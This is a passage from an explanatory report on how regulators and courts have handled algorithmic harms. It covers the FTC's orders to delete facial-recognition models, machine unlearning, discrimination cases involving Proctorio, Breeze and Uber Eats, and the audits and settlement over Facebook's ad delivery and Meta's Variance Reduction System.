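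In each case the company itself gave the FTC the proof. The promise to publish followed an advocacy group's request, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC can force an unwilling company to destroy a model.

### The FTC since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the first order under this plan on 22 December 2025. It was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews from a few prompts. In 2024 the FTC had argued that this gave customers the means to deceive the public, and Rytr had agreed not to offer such a service.

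The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that Rytr broke no law. The 2024 complaint said that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one, or that Rytr knew of any. The order also quotes the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024, arguing that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

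This is a reasonable argument, although a tool that produces thousands of reviews for one user gives more cause for suspicion than an ordinary writing tool. The argument has less bearing on the deletion orders, because Rytr was accused over what its customers might do, while Rite Aid's own staff had confronted real people. Everalbum was accused of breaking a promise and WW of breaking a specific rule. In the new order, the FTC accepts that companies should be held responsible for using AI to break the law or for lying about what their AI can do.

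The bigger effect may be on how long settlements last. FTC consent orders usually run for 20 years, but Rytr's lasted 53 weeks. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. A company negotiating with the FTC now has some reason to hope that later commissioners will cancel the order it signs. Deletion is an exception, since canceling an order doesn't restore a deleted model.

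The FTC still enforces privacy promises. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. OkCupid had given users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014, against its own privacy policy. The settlement included no fine. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports Clarifai's confirmation that it deleted about three million photos and the models it had trained on them, and that it certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

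Deletion still happens, but here it came twelve years after the photos changed hands. By then, Clarifai had had ample time to profit from any model it trained in 2014, and such a model would have been badly out of date. A deletion order costs a company much more if it comes while the model is still earning money.

### Could it work on a large general-purpose model?

Everalbum's model served a single purpose. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learn from billions of web pages and pictures, and their developers cannot vouch for each one.

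If a developer trained a model on five billion pictures, three million of which (0.06%) came unlawfully from a dating site, the "in whole or in part" wording would require it to destroy the entire model. Slaughter's reason for the remedy was to take away the benefit of the violation, but here the benefit is tiny, because the same model trained without those pictures would probably perform just as well.

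Retraining is the only sure way to remove the pictures' influence, and it is expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, over 65 times WW's fine. If the developer has a saved copy of the model from before it added the pictures, it can restart from there. But large developers usually mix their sources throughout training, so there may be no such copy.

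Researchers have looked for ways to remove data with less computation than full retraining, an area called "machine unlearning". Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed one approach in 2019. The developer splits the data into, for example, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by majority vote. If someone's data must be deleted, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a tenth of the computation. This guarantees that the deleted data no longer influences the system, and it can work for simple classifiers. It works poorly for large language models, because ten models each trained on a tenth of the data are weaker than one trained on all of it.

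The other approach adjusts the finished model until it stops reproducing the unwanted material. This takes little computing, but it can hide knowledge without removing it. In a 2024 study of language models, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models adjusted this way, while keeping their general abilities, retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget. After the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that reduces the computing needed to run them, the figure rose to 83%. A regulator who tested only the full-size version would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge remained.

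Even with a perfect removal method, someone would still have to decide what to remove. A person's address may appear both in the unlawful data and in a public register that the model was also trained on. Faces are harder still, because each photo slightly improves the model's general ability to tell faces apart, and the contribution of the OkCupid photos is not stored in any particular part of the model.

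Deletion is also difficult because models are easy to copy and adapt. A model is a file of numbers called weights, and even a very large one fits on a portable hard drive. Developers can make new models from an existing one by training it a little more for a special purpose or by training a smaller model on its answers. Whether an order covers these new models depends largely on its wording. The Everalbum order covered models developed "using" users' biometric information, and a developer could argue that a small model trained only on a big model's answers never used any. The Rite Aid order covered anything "derived" from the photos, which makes that argument harder.

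If the developer has published the weights, anyone may already have downloaded them. The FTC could order the company to take them off its website and to ask others to do the same, as Rite Aid had to ask its third parties. But the FTC can't recall copies held by strangers or by companies abroad, so those would stay in use.

Checking would be hard too, because an inspector can't confirm that no copy remains anywhere. A sworn statement helps, since the signer risks prosecution, but the signer may not know where all the copies are. The FTC would do better to demand an inventory first, listing each saved version of the model with a digital fingerprint, the data used to make it, the models made from it and everyone who received it. It could then compare the inventory with storage logs, interview the engineers and query the servers itself, as the Garante's inspectors did at Foodinho.

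### Is the remedy worth having?

The best argument for deletion is that a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Winters (2024), in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, argues that a business should not go on profiting from models it built or improved with illegally obtained data. Deletion also partly makes up for the FTC's limited power to impose fines. And it gives developers a reason to record which data went into which model, since a company without those records may have to delete all its models instead of one.

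However, deletion does nothing for the victims, and it brought Rite Aid's customers no apology or payment. The company's loss has little to do with the harm it caused, since one developer could lose an obsolete program and another its main product over the same three million photos. Deletion would also hurt customers who built their own services on the model, although they had done nothing wrong. A mistaken deletion is permanent, which is worrying when the agency itself now thinks that one of its AI complaints described no violation.

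There is a good case for deleting a specialised model that depends on unlawful data, such as a face recogniser built from customers' photo albums, because the company loses roughly what it gained and can start again with photos it has permission to use.

A deletion order would be disproportionate for a general-purpose model trained on a trace of unlawful data, and the developer would fight it in court. A more practical order would require the developer to remove the data from its collection at once, leave it out of every later training run, and withdraw the existing model by a fixed date. Developers replace their main models often, so a deadline of six or twelve months would cost them far less than immediate destruction. The FTC could also require the developer to deposit a sealed copy of the model with an independent custodian until any appeal ends. If the data were dangerous or intimate,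 such as medical files that users could extract with the right prompts, waiting a year would be indefensible, and the developer should have to take the model offline until it had retrained it.

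## Who must prove discrimination: exam software and a dating app, 2020–2024

Even with Rite Aid's own records, the FTC could not establish an error rate by race. A person in front of the camera has much less evidence. When Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, she had little more than the error messages on her screen. In equality law, that can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the other side. A year later, the dating app Breeze asked the Institute to rule on the app's algorithm, which the company did not fully understand either.

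### "Face not found"

During the pandemic VU held most of its exams online and used Proctorio, a program meant to prevent cheating. Before students could see the questions, the program checked the webcam image for a face. This is face detection, which only has to find a face and does not have to identify the person, unlike the face recognition used in Rite Aid's shops.

In the 2020–21 academic year, the exam software repeatedly showed Pocornie messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". It shut her out during exams several times, and she had to log in again. She told the Institute that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

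VU denied that the student's skin colour had anything to do with her trouble logging in. It asked Proctorio, which replied that an outside investigation had found nothing wrong. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that VU thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation, since other students had also had trouble logging in and none had complained about their skin colour.

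On 9 December 2022 the Institute published an interim ruling in Pocornie's favour. According to its press release, reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), two facts together raised a presumption of discrimination. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble several times, and academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on darker skin.

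Neither fact shows how Proctorio treats dark-skinned students. The Institute accepted this gap because Pocornie had no effective way to examine the program, and the EU's Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on more general data. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that, under the Court's case law, a lack of transparency can also help shift the burden of proof to the respondent.

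VU had not yet met that burden of proof. The study Proctorio cited could not be checked because it was not public, and the university's login data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide better evidence. It seems right that the university had to find it, because VU chose the software and could have made access to test results a condition of buying it. The education minister, Dijkgraaf (2022), had also told parliament that educational institutions are responsible for keeping education free of discrimination.

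### What the login data could settle

VU then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors, and this time the Institute was satisfied. In its final ruling, on 17 October 2023, it found that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students. In one exam she had taken longer over the check and had to restart, but the Institute attributed this to other causes, such as a poor connection or her glasses.

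According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie took 15 exams and got into each within a minute, apart from one delay of two minutes. In a support chat at the time, she identified her glasses as the problem. No other exam had a chat attached, so Proctorio concluded that she had got into the others within two attempts.

If those figures are right, they cast doubt on the most alarming claim about the software. VICE's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reported a student software researcher's finding that Proctorio used a model that missed Black faces more than half the time. If the model had randomly missed Pocornie's face on half of all attempts, she would have had about a 2% chance of getting through the other 14 exams with no more than two attempts each.

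But she used a lamp, so the login times only show how the program performed with that workaround. A student who needs a bright light in her eyes to log in within a minute looks the same in the log as one who doesn't. If needing the lamp was itself the disadvantage, the log could not show it.

Comparing one student with all the others has another weakness, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose 1,000 students, 30 of whom have dark skin, each take 15 exams. The program fails at 20% of the dark-skinned students' logins but only 5% of everyone else's.

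The average failure rate over all students is then 5.45%, close to the 5% that most of them experience. The university could truthfully report that nearly nine in ten failed logins involved lighter-skinned students, because there are so many more of them. A dark-skinned student could expect three failures over the year, but that would not make her stand out, because about 35 of the 970 lighter-skinned students would have at least three by chance.

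Proctorio's figures suggest roughly one failure in 15 for Pocornie, which is somewhat better evidence for the university. That result is nearly three times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at a 20% rate, but it still leaves plenty of room for doubt.

Comparing the two groups would remove most of the doubt. The 30 dark-skinned students would have about 90 failures in 450 logins, compared with 22 or 23 at everyone else's rate. But to compare them, a university has to know which of its students have dark skin, and it would not normally record this.

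VU could have found out more simply by asking volunteers with different skin tones to sit at the same desk, with the same laptop and the lamp off, and counting how often the program failed to detect each of them. It could have repeated the test with glasses and with a slow connection. This is as close as anyone can get to Collier's test at St George's, and it needs no data on the student body.

The Institute did not require such a test and judged only whether the software had disadvantaged Pocornie. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticises the Institute for looking at her case in isolation. The digital rights group had analysed the professor's report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination.

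The Institute's approach is defensible, because the student's complaint was about what had happened to her. But it let the two sides use different kinds of evidence. General research about face detection was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the university then rebutted with its own records about her. The university never had to establish that the program worked equally well for everyone. The Institute said that its decision did not exclude discrimination by Proctorio or similar software in other situations, so another student with the same complaint would have to bring a new case.

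The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was also lenient about the university's failure to test the software first. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the Institute understood why VU, under pressure from the pandemic, had relied on the supplier's information. The Institute had told employers in its 2022 advice on recruitment that checking a digital system for bias takes active effort both before and after they start using it. Pandemic pressure might excuse a missing check in March 2020, but it is a weaker excuse for exams a year later.

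The Institute found against VU only on its handling of Pocornie's complaint. The university had taken seven months to deal with it, which anyone could prove from the dates on the letters. According to Ad Valvas, the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, but VU's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), mentions only a lack of care. VU apologised, promised to review its complaints procedure and said it would reconsider remote exams. Proctorio then ended its contract with the university. In *Our Commitment to Our Principles*, Proctorio's founder, Olsen, gave the handling of the complaint as the reason.

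### Breeze reports itself

No one had accused the dating app Breeze of discrimination. Graduates of Delft University of Technology founded it in 2020, and about 30,000 people used it each month. The app shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. If two people like each other, Breeze arranges a date without any chatting beforehand and charges them for it. Users of other apps can keep swiping until they reach people the algorithm ranked low, but Breeze's users see only the few profiles it picks.

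After some users said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity, Breeze looked into its app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned people less often. Breeze voluntarily asked the Institute whether it could adjust the algorithm, and whether it could go further and improve dark-skinned users' chances of a match. The fullest account is *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025).

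Breeze's algorithm estimated the chance of a match from the text of people's profiles and from earlier users' likes, and favoured profiles with a high chance. It had no access to photos, and Breeze never asked about ethnicity, but an algorithm can learn a racial preference from profile text and likes even without data on race.

Suppose three quarters of an app's users are light-skinned and one quarter dark-skinned. Everyone likes 11 of every 100 profiles from their own group and 7 of every 100 from the other. Because most viewers are light-skinned, a light-skinned person gets 10 likes per 100 showings and a dark-skinned person gets 8. If the app shows only a few profiles a day and picks those with the most likes, this difference can decide who appears at all. Computer scientists call this popularity bias.

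The survey complaint could also arise if the app learned each user's taste perfectly and so mostly showed people their own group. Users would notice the lack of diversity even if dark-skinned profiles appeared as often as light-skinned ones overall. To check this, Breeze needed to count how often it showed each group, but it had no record of which group each user belonged to.

On 6 September 2023, the Institute ruled that the app was a service covered by the Dutch Equal Treatment Act, and that users who were shown less often had less access to it. It found no direct discrimination because the algorithm did not use ethnicity, but it found indirect discrimination after accepting Breeze's own assumptions. Users may have ethnic preferences in choosing a date, but Breeze was not allowed to amplify them. Breeze was therefore allowed and obliged to correct the algorithm.

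The Institute also held that a correction would not be positive discrimination, since it would put dark-skinned users in a more equal position, not a privileged one. This is the most valuable part of the ruling for companies because the rules on positive discrimination are strict. For instance, the Institute rejected a 2019 scheme in which Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women, but approved a later version limited to fields in which women held fewer than 35% of posts.

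In *Kalanke*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose a man based on his individual circumstances. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that a correction to an algorithm would probably be unlawful if courts treated it as a quota. The paper argues that treating it this way would often be a mistake, because it assumes that the uncorrected algorithm was neutral.

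This argument is convincing for popularity bias, which the app adds to its users' preferences. It is less convincing if the app only passes those preferences on. Showing dark-skinned people more often than the preferences would suggest may still be a good idea, but in that case it is harder to describe as fixing a fault in the software.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute cited no research for Breeze's assumptions. They found research that makes these assumptions plausible, including a European study in which people tended to prefer their own ethnic group, but nobody had tested whether dark-skinned users of this app were at a disadvantage.

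The Institute also did not ask whether Breeze could justify the effect. They think it might have been able to. Matching people is probably a legitimate aim, and Breeze could perhaps have shown that its algorithm produced more dates than random suggestions. It would have been harder to prove that no other workable algorithm did less harm. If Breeze had proved that too, its algorithm would have been lawful from the start.

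The Institute found that Breeze was obliged to act, reasoning that the company had offered no justification for its algorithm. That would be fair if Breeze had been defending itself against a complaint. But Breeze had asked for permission to change the algorithm and had no reason to defend the old one, which weakens the finding. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of what Breeze's algorithm did, though it is good advice on what a company may do.

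### Measuring bias without ethnicity data

The Institute said that Breeze discriminates if it shows dark-skinned people comparatively less often. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that computer scientists could measure this in several ways, which often contradict each other. For example, an app might show the average light-skinned person 50 times a week and the average dark-skinned person 40 times, with light-skinned people getting 10 likes per 100 showings and dark-skinned people getting 8, as before.

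| Measure | What it compares | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average showings | 50 | 40 | Unequal |
| Conditional demographic parity | Showings of people who open the app daily | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| | Showings of people who open it weekly | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| Equity | Showings for each like per 100 | 5 | 5 | Equal |

The figures in the table are consistent if two thirds of the light-skinned users but only one third of the dark-skinned users open the app daily. A company could pick either of the last two measures and declare its app fair. But dark-skinned users may open the app less because it has found them fewer dates, in which case a company using the second measure would be justifying discrimination by one of its effects. The third measure counts popularity as merit, so a company using it could justify showing someone less because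 of other users' racial preferences. For this reason, De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the third measure is less suitable for dating.

All three measures need data on users' ethnicity. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of such data in principle, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no exception that suited Breeze. Breeze could ask for explicit consent, but users who agreed might differ from those who refused. As the law stood in 2025, the EU's AI Act allowed an exception for correcting bias only in "high-risk" systems, which did not include dating apps.

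The Institute knew about the conflict. In the same 2022 recruitment advice, it had told the government that privacy law left no room to record protected characteristics in order to check what algorithms did. A year later it told Breeze to prevent a disadvantage that, on this view, Breeze was not allowed to count. (The problem is smaller for sex, which the GDPR does not treat as sensitive data and which was the ground in the Institute's 2025 ruling on Facebook's job adverts.)

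De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius are probably too pessimistic about consent. They are right that volunteers can't give a complete answer, but an equality body doesn't need one. If 500 volunteers told Breeze their ethnicity, and the dark-skinned ones appeared a fifth less often than the others, that would be much better evidence than the survey remarks the Institute relied on. Breeze would then have to explain why the volunteers were unusual.

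Some methods need no sensitive data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, whose checks disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. The paper's unsupervised method, meant for cases where nobody has demographic data, searches for clusters of similar people whom a system treats differently. An investigator still has to work out who is in the cluster and whether the law protects them.

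Breeze could also address popularity bias directly. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a proposal to make every recommendation mutual, so an app that shows Noor to Daan also shows Daan to Noor. If every active user receives five profiles a day, each is also shown to five people a day. Another proposal gives priority to people with a low estimated chance of a match. Either could make users wait longer for a date, and researchers have not yet established that these changes reduce discrimination on dating apps. To check, Breeze would again need to know its users' ethnicity.

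Some remedies do not involve the algorithm. Breeze used to send couples only to bars, which may have put off some Muslims. It now also lets couples choose their own venue.

### The Uber Eats settlement

Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the successor to the body that investigated St George's, helped a worker sue. Pa Edrissa Manjang had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. The app regularly asked him for a selfie, which face recognition software compared with a stored picture. He repeatedly had trouble with these checks, and in 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches", according to his solicitors, Bates Wells.

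In October 2021 an Uber Eats courier brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation to an employment tribunal. The EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded his case, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that the union regarded the sheer number of selfies as racial harassment.

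Uber tried to have the claims struck out, arguing that Manjang had lost access through human error unrelated to his race (BCLP, *UK HR Two Minute Monthly*, 2024). The judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed the refusal in September 2023 (Moss, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*, 2024). Meanwhile, Manjang applied three times to amend his claims as Uber disclosed more about how its checks worked (Biometric Update, *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*). The tribunal had listed the final hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled that March for an undisclosed sum.

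Manjang received money and works for Uber Eats again, neither of which the Dutch Institute could have ordered. But after 29 months, no tribunal had decided whether the software was biased. Uber still maintained that he had not lost access because of automated face verification, and that its checks included "robust human review" (The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks*). That is hard to reconcile with its argument in the tribunal that human error was to blame.

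A hearing could have tested both statements. Comparing the rejected selfies with Manjang's face would have shown whether the software had failed to recognise him. The reviewers could have said whether they had looked at the photos or just confirmed the mismatch. It would have been hardest to establish whether dark-skinned couriers in general failed the check more often, because Uber would have needed to know its couriers' ethnicity. But the tribunal could have ordered a test on volunteers, or drawn its own conclusions if Uber had never run one.

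Because Manjang's case settled without a finding, another courier with the same complaint can't cite it as proof and has to find their own evidence and money. Claimants can't reasonably be expected to refuse a good offer to help strangers. The EHRC can also investigate a company itself, as its predecessor did at St George's, and a settlement with one courier would not end such an investigation.

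## Job and housing adverts on Facebook, 2019–2025

Manjang could not test Uber's face check on other couriers, but anyone with a bank card can test how Facebook distributes adverts by buying one, leaving it open to all adults and looking up in Facebook's own statistics how many men and women saw it. In the Netherlands and France, complainants relied on test adverts of this kind. Authorities in both countries and in the United States have acted against Meta, Facebook's owner, over how it distributes adverts for homes or jobs.

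### How an advert open to everyone gets a skewed audience

An advertiser first chooses an audience, such as all adults within 30 kilometres of Rotterdam, which is called targeting. The budget rarely covers the whole audience, so Facebook decides which of these people see the advert, which is called delivery. Discrimination law is easy to apply to an employer who excludes women when targeting. It is harder to apply to delivery because the employer may have wanted to reach everyone.

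Each time a user scrolls to a free advertising slot, Facebook runs an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that picks the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, usually click on the advert. Facebook normally sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

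Suppose a garage pays €10 per click for an advert for a mechanic's job. Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, and the quality score adds 5 cents. The advert is then worth 25 cents in an auction to reach a man and 15 cents in an auction to reach a woman. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth anything between 10 and 30 cents, the garage wins three in four auctions for men and one in four for women. Three quarters of the people who see the advert are men, although the garage targeted both sexes equally and Facebook predicted that men were only twice as likely to click.

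Other advertisers can skew an advert's audience even if the prediction is the same for both sexes. Suppose the garage's advert is worth 20 cents for everyone, but shops that sell to women raise the rival values in auctions for women by 5 cents. The garage still wins half its auctions for men but only a quarter of those for women, so two thirds of its audience are men.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) adds a third cause, that groups may really differ in how often they click. Even perfectly accurate predictions would then produce a skew, and an equal distribution would get the advertiser fewer clicks. So the skew is not simply a programming error that Meta could fix.

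### The audit of 2019

On 28 March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, charged Facebook with housing discrimination in both the targeting and the delivery of adverts. Facebook replied that HUD had no evidence of discrimination in delivery. Within weeks, researchers at two American universities and the advocacy group Upturn produced such evidence.

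Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts. They first varied the budget while keeping the advert and the target audience the same. The people reached were over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one. A small employer could therefore reach a lower share of women simply because it had less to spend.

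Next they advertised bodybuilding and cosmetics to the same kind of audience, without targeting either sex. On average, over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding advert were men, and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics advert were women. The picture mattered far more than the text. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the shares of men and women almost reversed within an hour, while men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

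That suggested Facebook was judging the pictures itself rather than waiting for people's reactions. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so users saw a blank white square while the image data stayed in the file. In a run open to all American adults, about 60% of the people shown the invisible "masculine" pictures were men, compared with about 45% for the invisible "feminine" ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference almost certainly came from Facebook's software.

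Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to upload lists of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook reports the region in which people see an advert, so the researchers could infer viewers' race from their region.

The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, targeting the same audience at the same time and with the same budget. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male. Women made up 85% of the audience reached by adverts for supermarket cashier jobs, and Black users made up 75% of the audience reached by adverts for taxi jobs.

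The results for race are a little weaker than those for sex. The job adverts used one version of the voter lists, in which the white voters and the Black voters lived in different regions. If people around Charlotte were keener on driving taxis than people around Raleigh, that would look like a racial difference. For the housing adverts, the researchers avoided this problem by running each advert a second time with the regions reversed.

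Some housing adverts had an audience that was over 72% Black, while others had one that was only 51% Black. A neutral advert that linked to Google had a share similar to the higher figure, so the 51% adverts reached unusually few Black users. An auditor who assumed that a fair audience must be half Black would have wrongly blamed the 72% adverts.

Later audits found the same kind of skew elsewhere. In 2021 Basileal Imana and two colleagues compared adverts for jobs with the same requirements, such as delivery driver for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers were more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one, which a difference in qualifications can't explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*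 (2024) applied this paired method to college adverts. According to Corpus and Koenecke, audits found that adverts for predatory colleges were more likely to go to Black users than to white ones. They also found that a US state agency's Google adverts for a website that helps people start businesses were consistently skewed towards men, although the agency wanted an audience split equally between men and women.

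### The American settlement

HUD and private groups challenged different parts of Facebook's advertising system. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, agreeing to stop advertisers from choosing the audience for housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. Claims Journal (2022) reports that the Justice Department, which had to take HUD's case to court, pointed out that the 2019 settlement did not cover delivery by machine-learning algorithms. The department negotiated with Meta for three years and filed its lawsuit and their settlement on the same day, 21 June 2022.

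Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid $115,054, the legal maximum and about half a minute's revenue for the company that year. It denied any wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether skewed delivery breaks the Fair Housing Act. Meta also had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. But the main obligation was to build something new, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Its engineers describe it in Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It works like this:

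1. The advertiser labels the advert as housing. Meta also looks for housing adverts itself and refuses to run unlabelled ones.
2. Meta samples the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advert on its platforms in the past 30 days. It works out how many of all those showings went to each sex and each ethnic group. If women got 55% of them, they should get 55% of the showings of the new advert.
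3. Once enough people have seen the advert, Meta counts who they were. It takes their sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and postcodes, using census statistics. It adds random noise to the counts for race to protect individuals.
4. It calculates the variance, which is the share of showings it would have to move from one group to another to reach the right distribution. If men should get 50% of showings but got 60%, the variance is 10%.
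5. In later auctions, a machine-learning model adjusts the advertiser's bid for each user up or down, which changes the advert's chance of winning. The model does not receive the user's sex or race. It receives a string of numbers that summarises the user, and the latest measurement of which groups have seen the advert too little.
6. Meta repeats the measurement and the adjustment while the advert runs.

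To raise the right bids, the model has to infer from those numbers which users probably belong to a group that has seen too little of the advert. It uses proxies to correct a skew that proxies may have caused. This is awkward but hard to avoid unless Meta feeds race into the auction directly.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing adverts that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares the targets with the results for May to August 2024:

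| Variance allowed | Target, adverts with 300+ showings | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 showings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but the targets allow some imbalance. An advert that should go equally to men and women can go 60% to men and still meet the 10% limit, and nearly one in five of the larger adverts can miss that limit for race without Meta missing its target.

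### Checking the checker

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the outside reviewer that the agreement required. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, and the Justice Department consented. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse figures for each housing advert, and Guidehouse recalculated the results. Its results matched Meta's exactly on every measure, as they should when two parties apply the same formula to the same figures.

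Guidehouse also generated synthetic data to test how Meta sampled users and estimated their race, and found that the results depended on how certain Meta had to be before it assigned someone to a racial group. Meta had left out some ad impressions, such as those shown to people whose sex it didn't know, but Guidehouse calculated that there were too few of these to change the outcome. The tests could reveal flaws in Meta's method but not errors in its counts of real users, because Guidehouse had no access to data on individuals and ran no adverts of its own.

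Imana and colleagues could not leave the housing label off real housing adverts without breaking Meta's rules. Instead, they ran adverts for other things, such as golf and hair products, once with the label and once without. The 36 pairs cost at most $20 per advert, or at most $1,440 in all.

The system worked as designed. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was always above 10% without the label and always below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the correct distribution from the average of the labelled adverts, which favours the system because it compares those adverts with their own average. But the shift also appears in the raw figures. The hair product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the label and 43–44% Black with it.

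Labelled adverts reached almost 10% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the hair product advert. This is called levelling down, and the settlement allows it because its targets cover only the distribution of showings, not their number.

The wording of the targets leaves two other gaps. The targets count showings rather than people, so an advert that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. They also treat all adverts above the minimum size alike, so the 19% that may miss the 10% limit for race could be the largest ones. Imana and colleagues calculated the effect using a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, because they had no data on housing adverts. Leaving out the largest 19% of that sample would exempt almost 79% of all showings from the correction.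 The researchers don't accuse Meta of doing this, but they recommend that the reviewer check for it.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that the system ignores disability and national origin, although the government's complaint covered both. She also thinks the goal should not depend on earlier delivery. This is a fair criticism of step 2, because if women cost more to reach and so saw fewer adverts last month, their share of the next advert's audience will be lower too.

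### After housing, and after June 2026

Meta launched the system for housing adverts in the United States in January 2023. In October, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that the system now also covered job and credit adverts there, and that Meta would soon use it for housing and job adverts in Canada. The settlement did not require either expansion.

Meta's voluntary correction for job and credit adverts seems to be much weaker than the one for housing. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair product advert as a job or credit advert instead of housing, its audience was still 55–60% Black, so most of the skew remained. This is thin evidence, because they tested only one advert on three audiences. Meta has no public targets for job adverts, so it has not broken any promise if the correction hardly works.

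According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the court was to supervise Meta until 27 June 2026. The agreement did not require Meta to run the system after that date, even for housing. Corpus and Koenecke describe the system as still in use, but they wrote their paper before the agreement ended and presented it at a conference that same week. The Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, although a report every four months for four years should have produced about ten.

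The government's promise not to sue Meta again over the same practices also expired with the agreement. The government could now bring a new case if Meta switched the system off, but that has become unlikely since it turned away from disparate impact claims. A private group such as the National Fair Housing Alliance would have to sue instead, and it couldn't cite the 2022 settlement as proof because Meta admitted nothing.

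### The Dutch ruling

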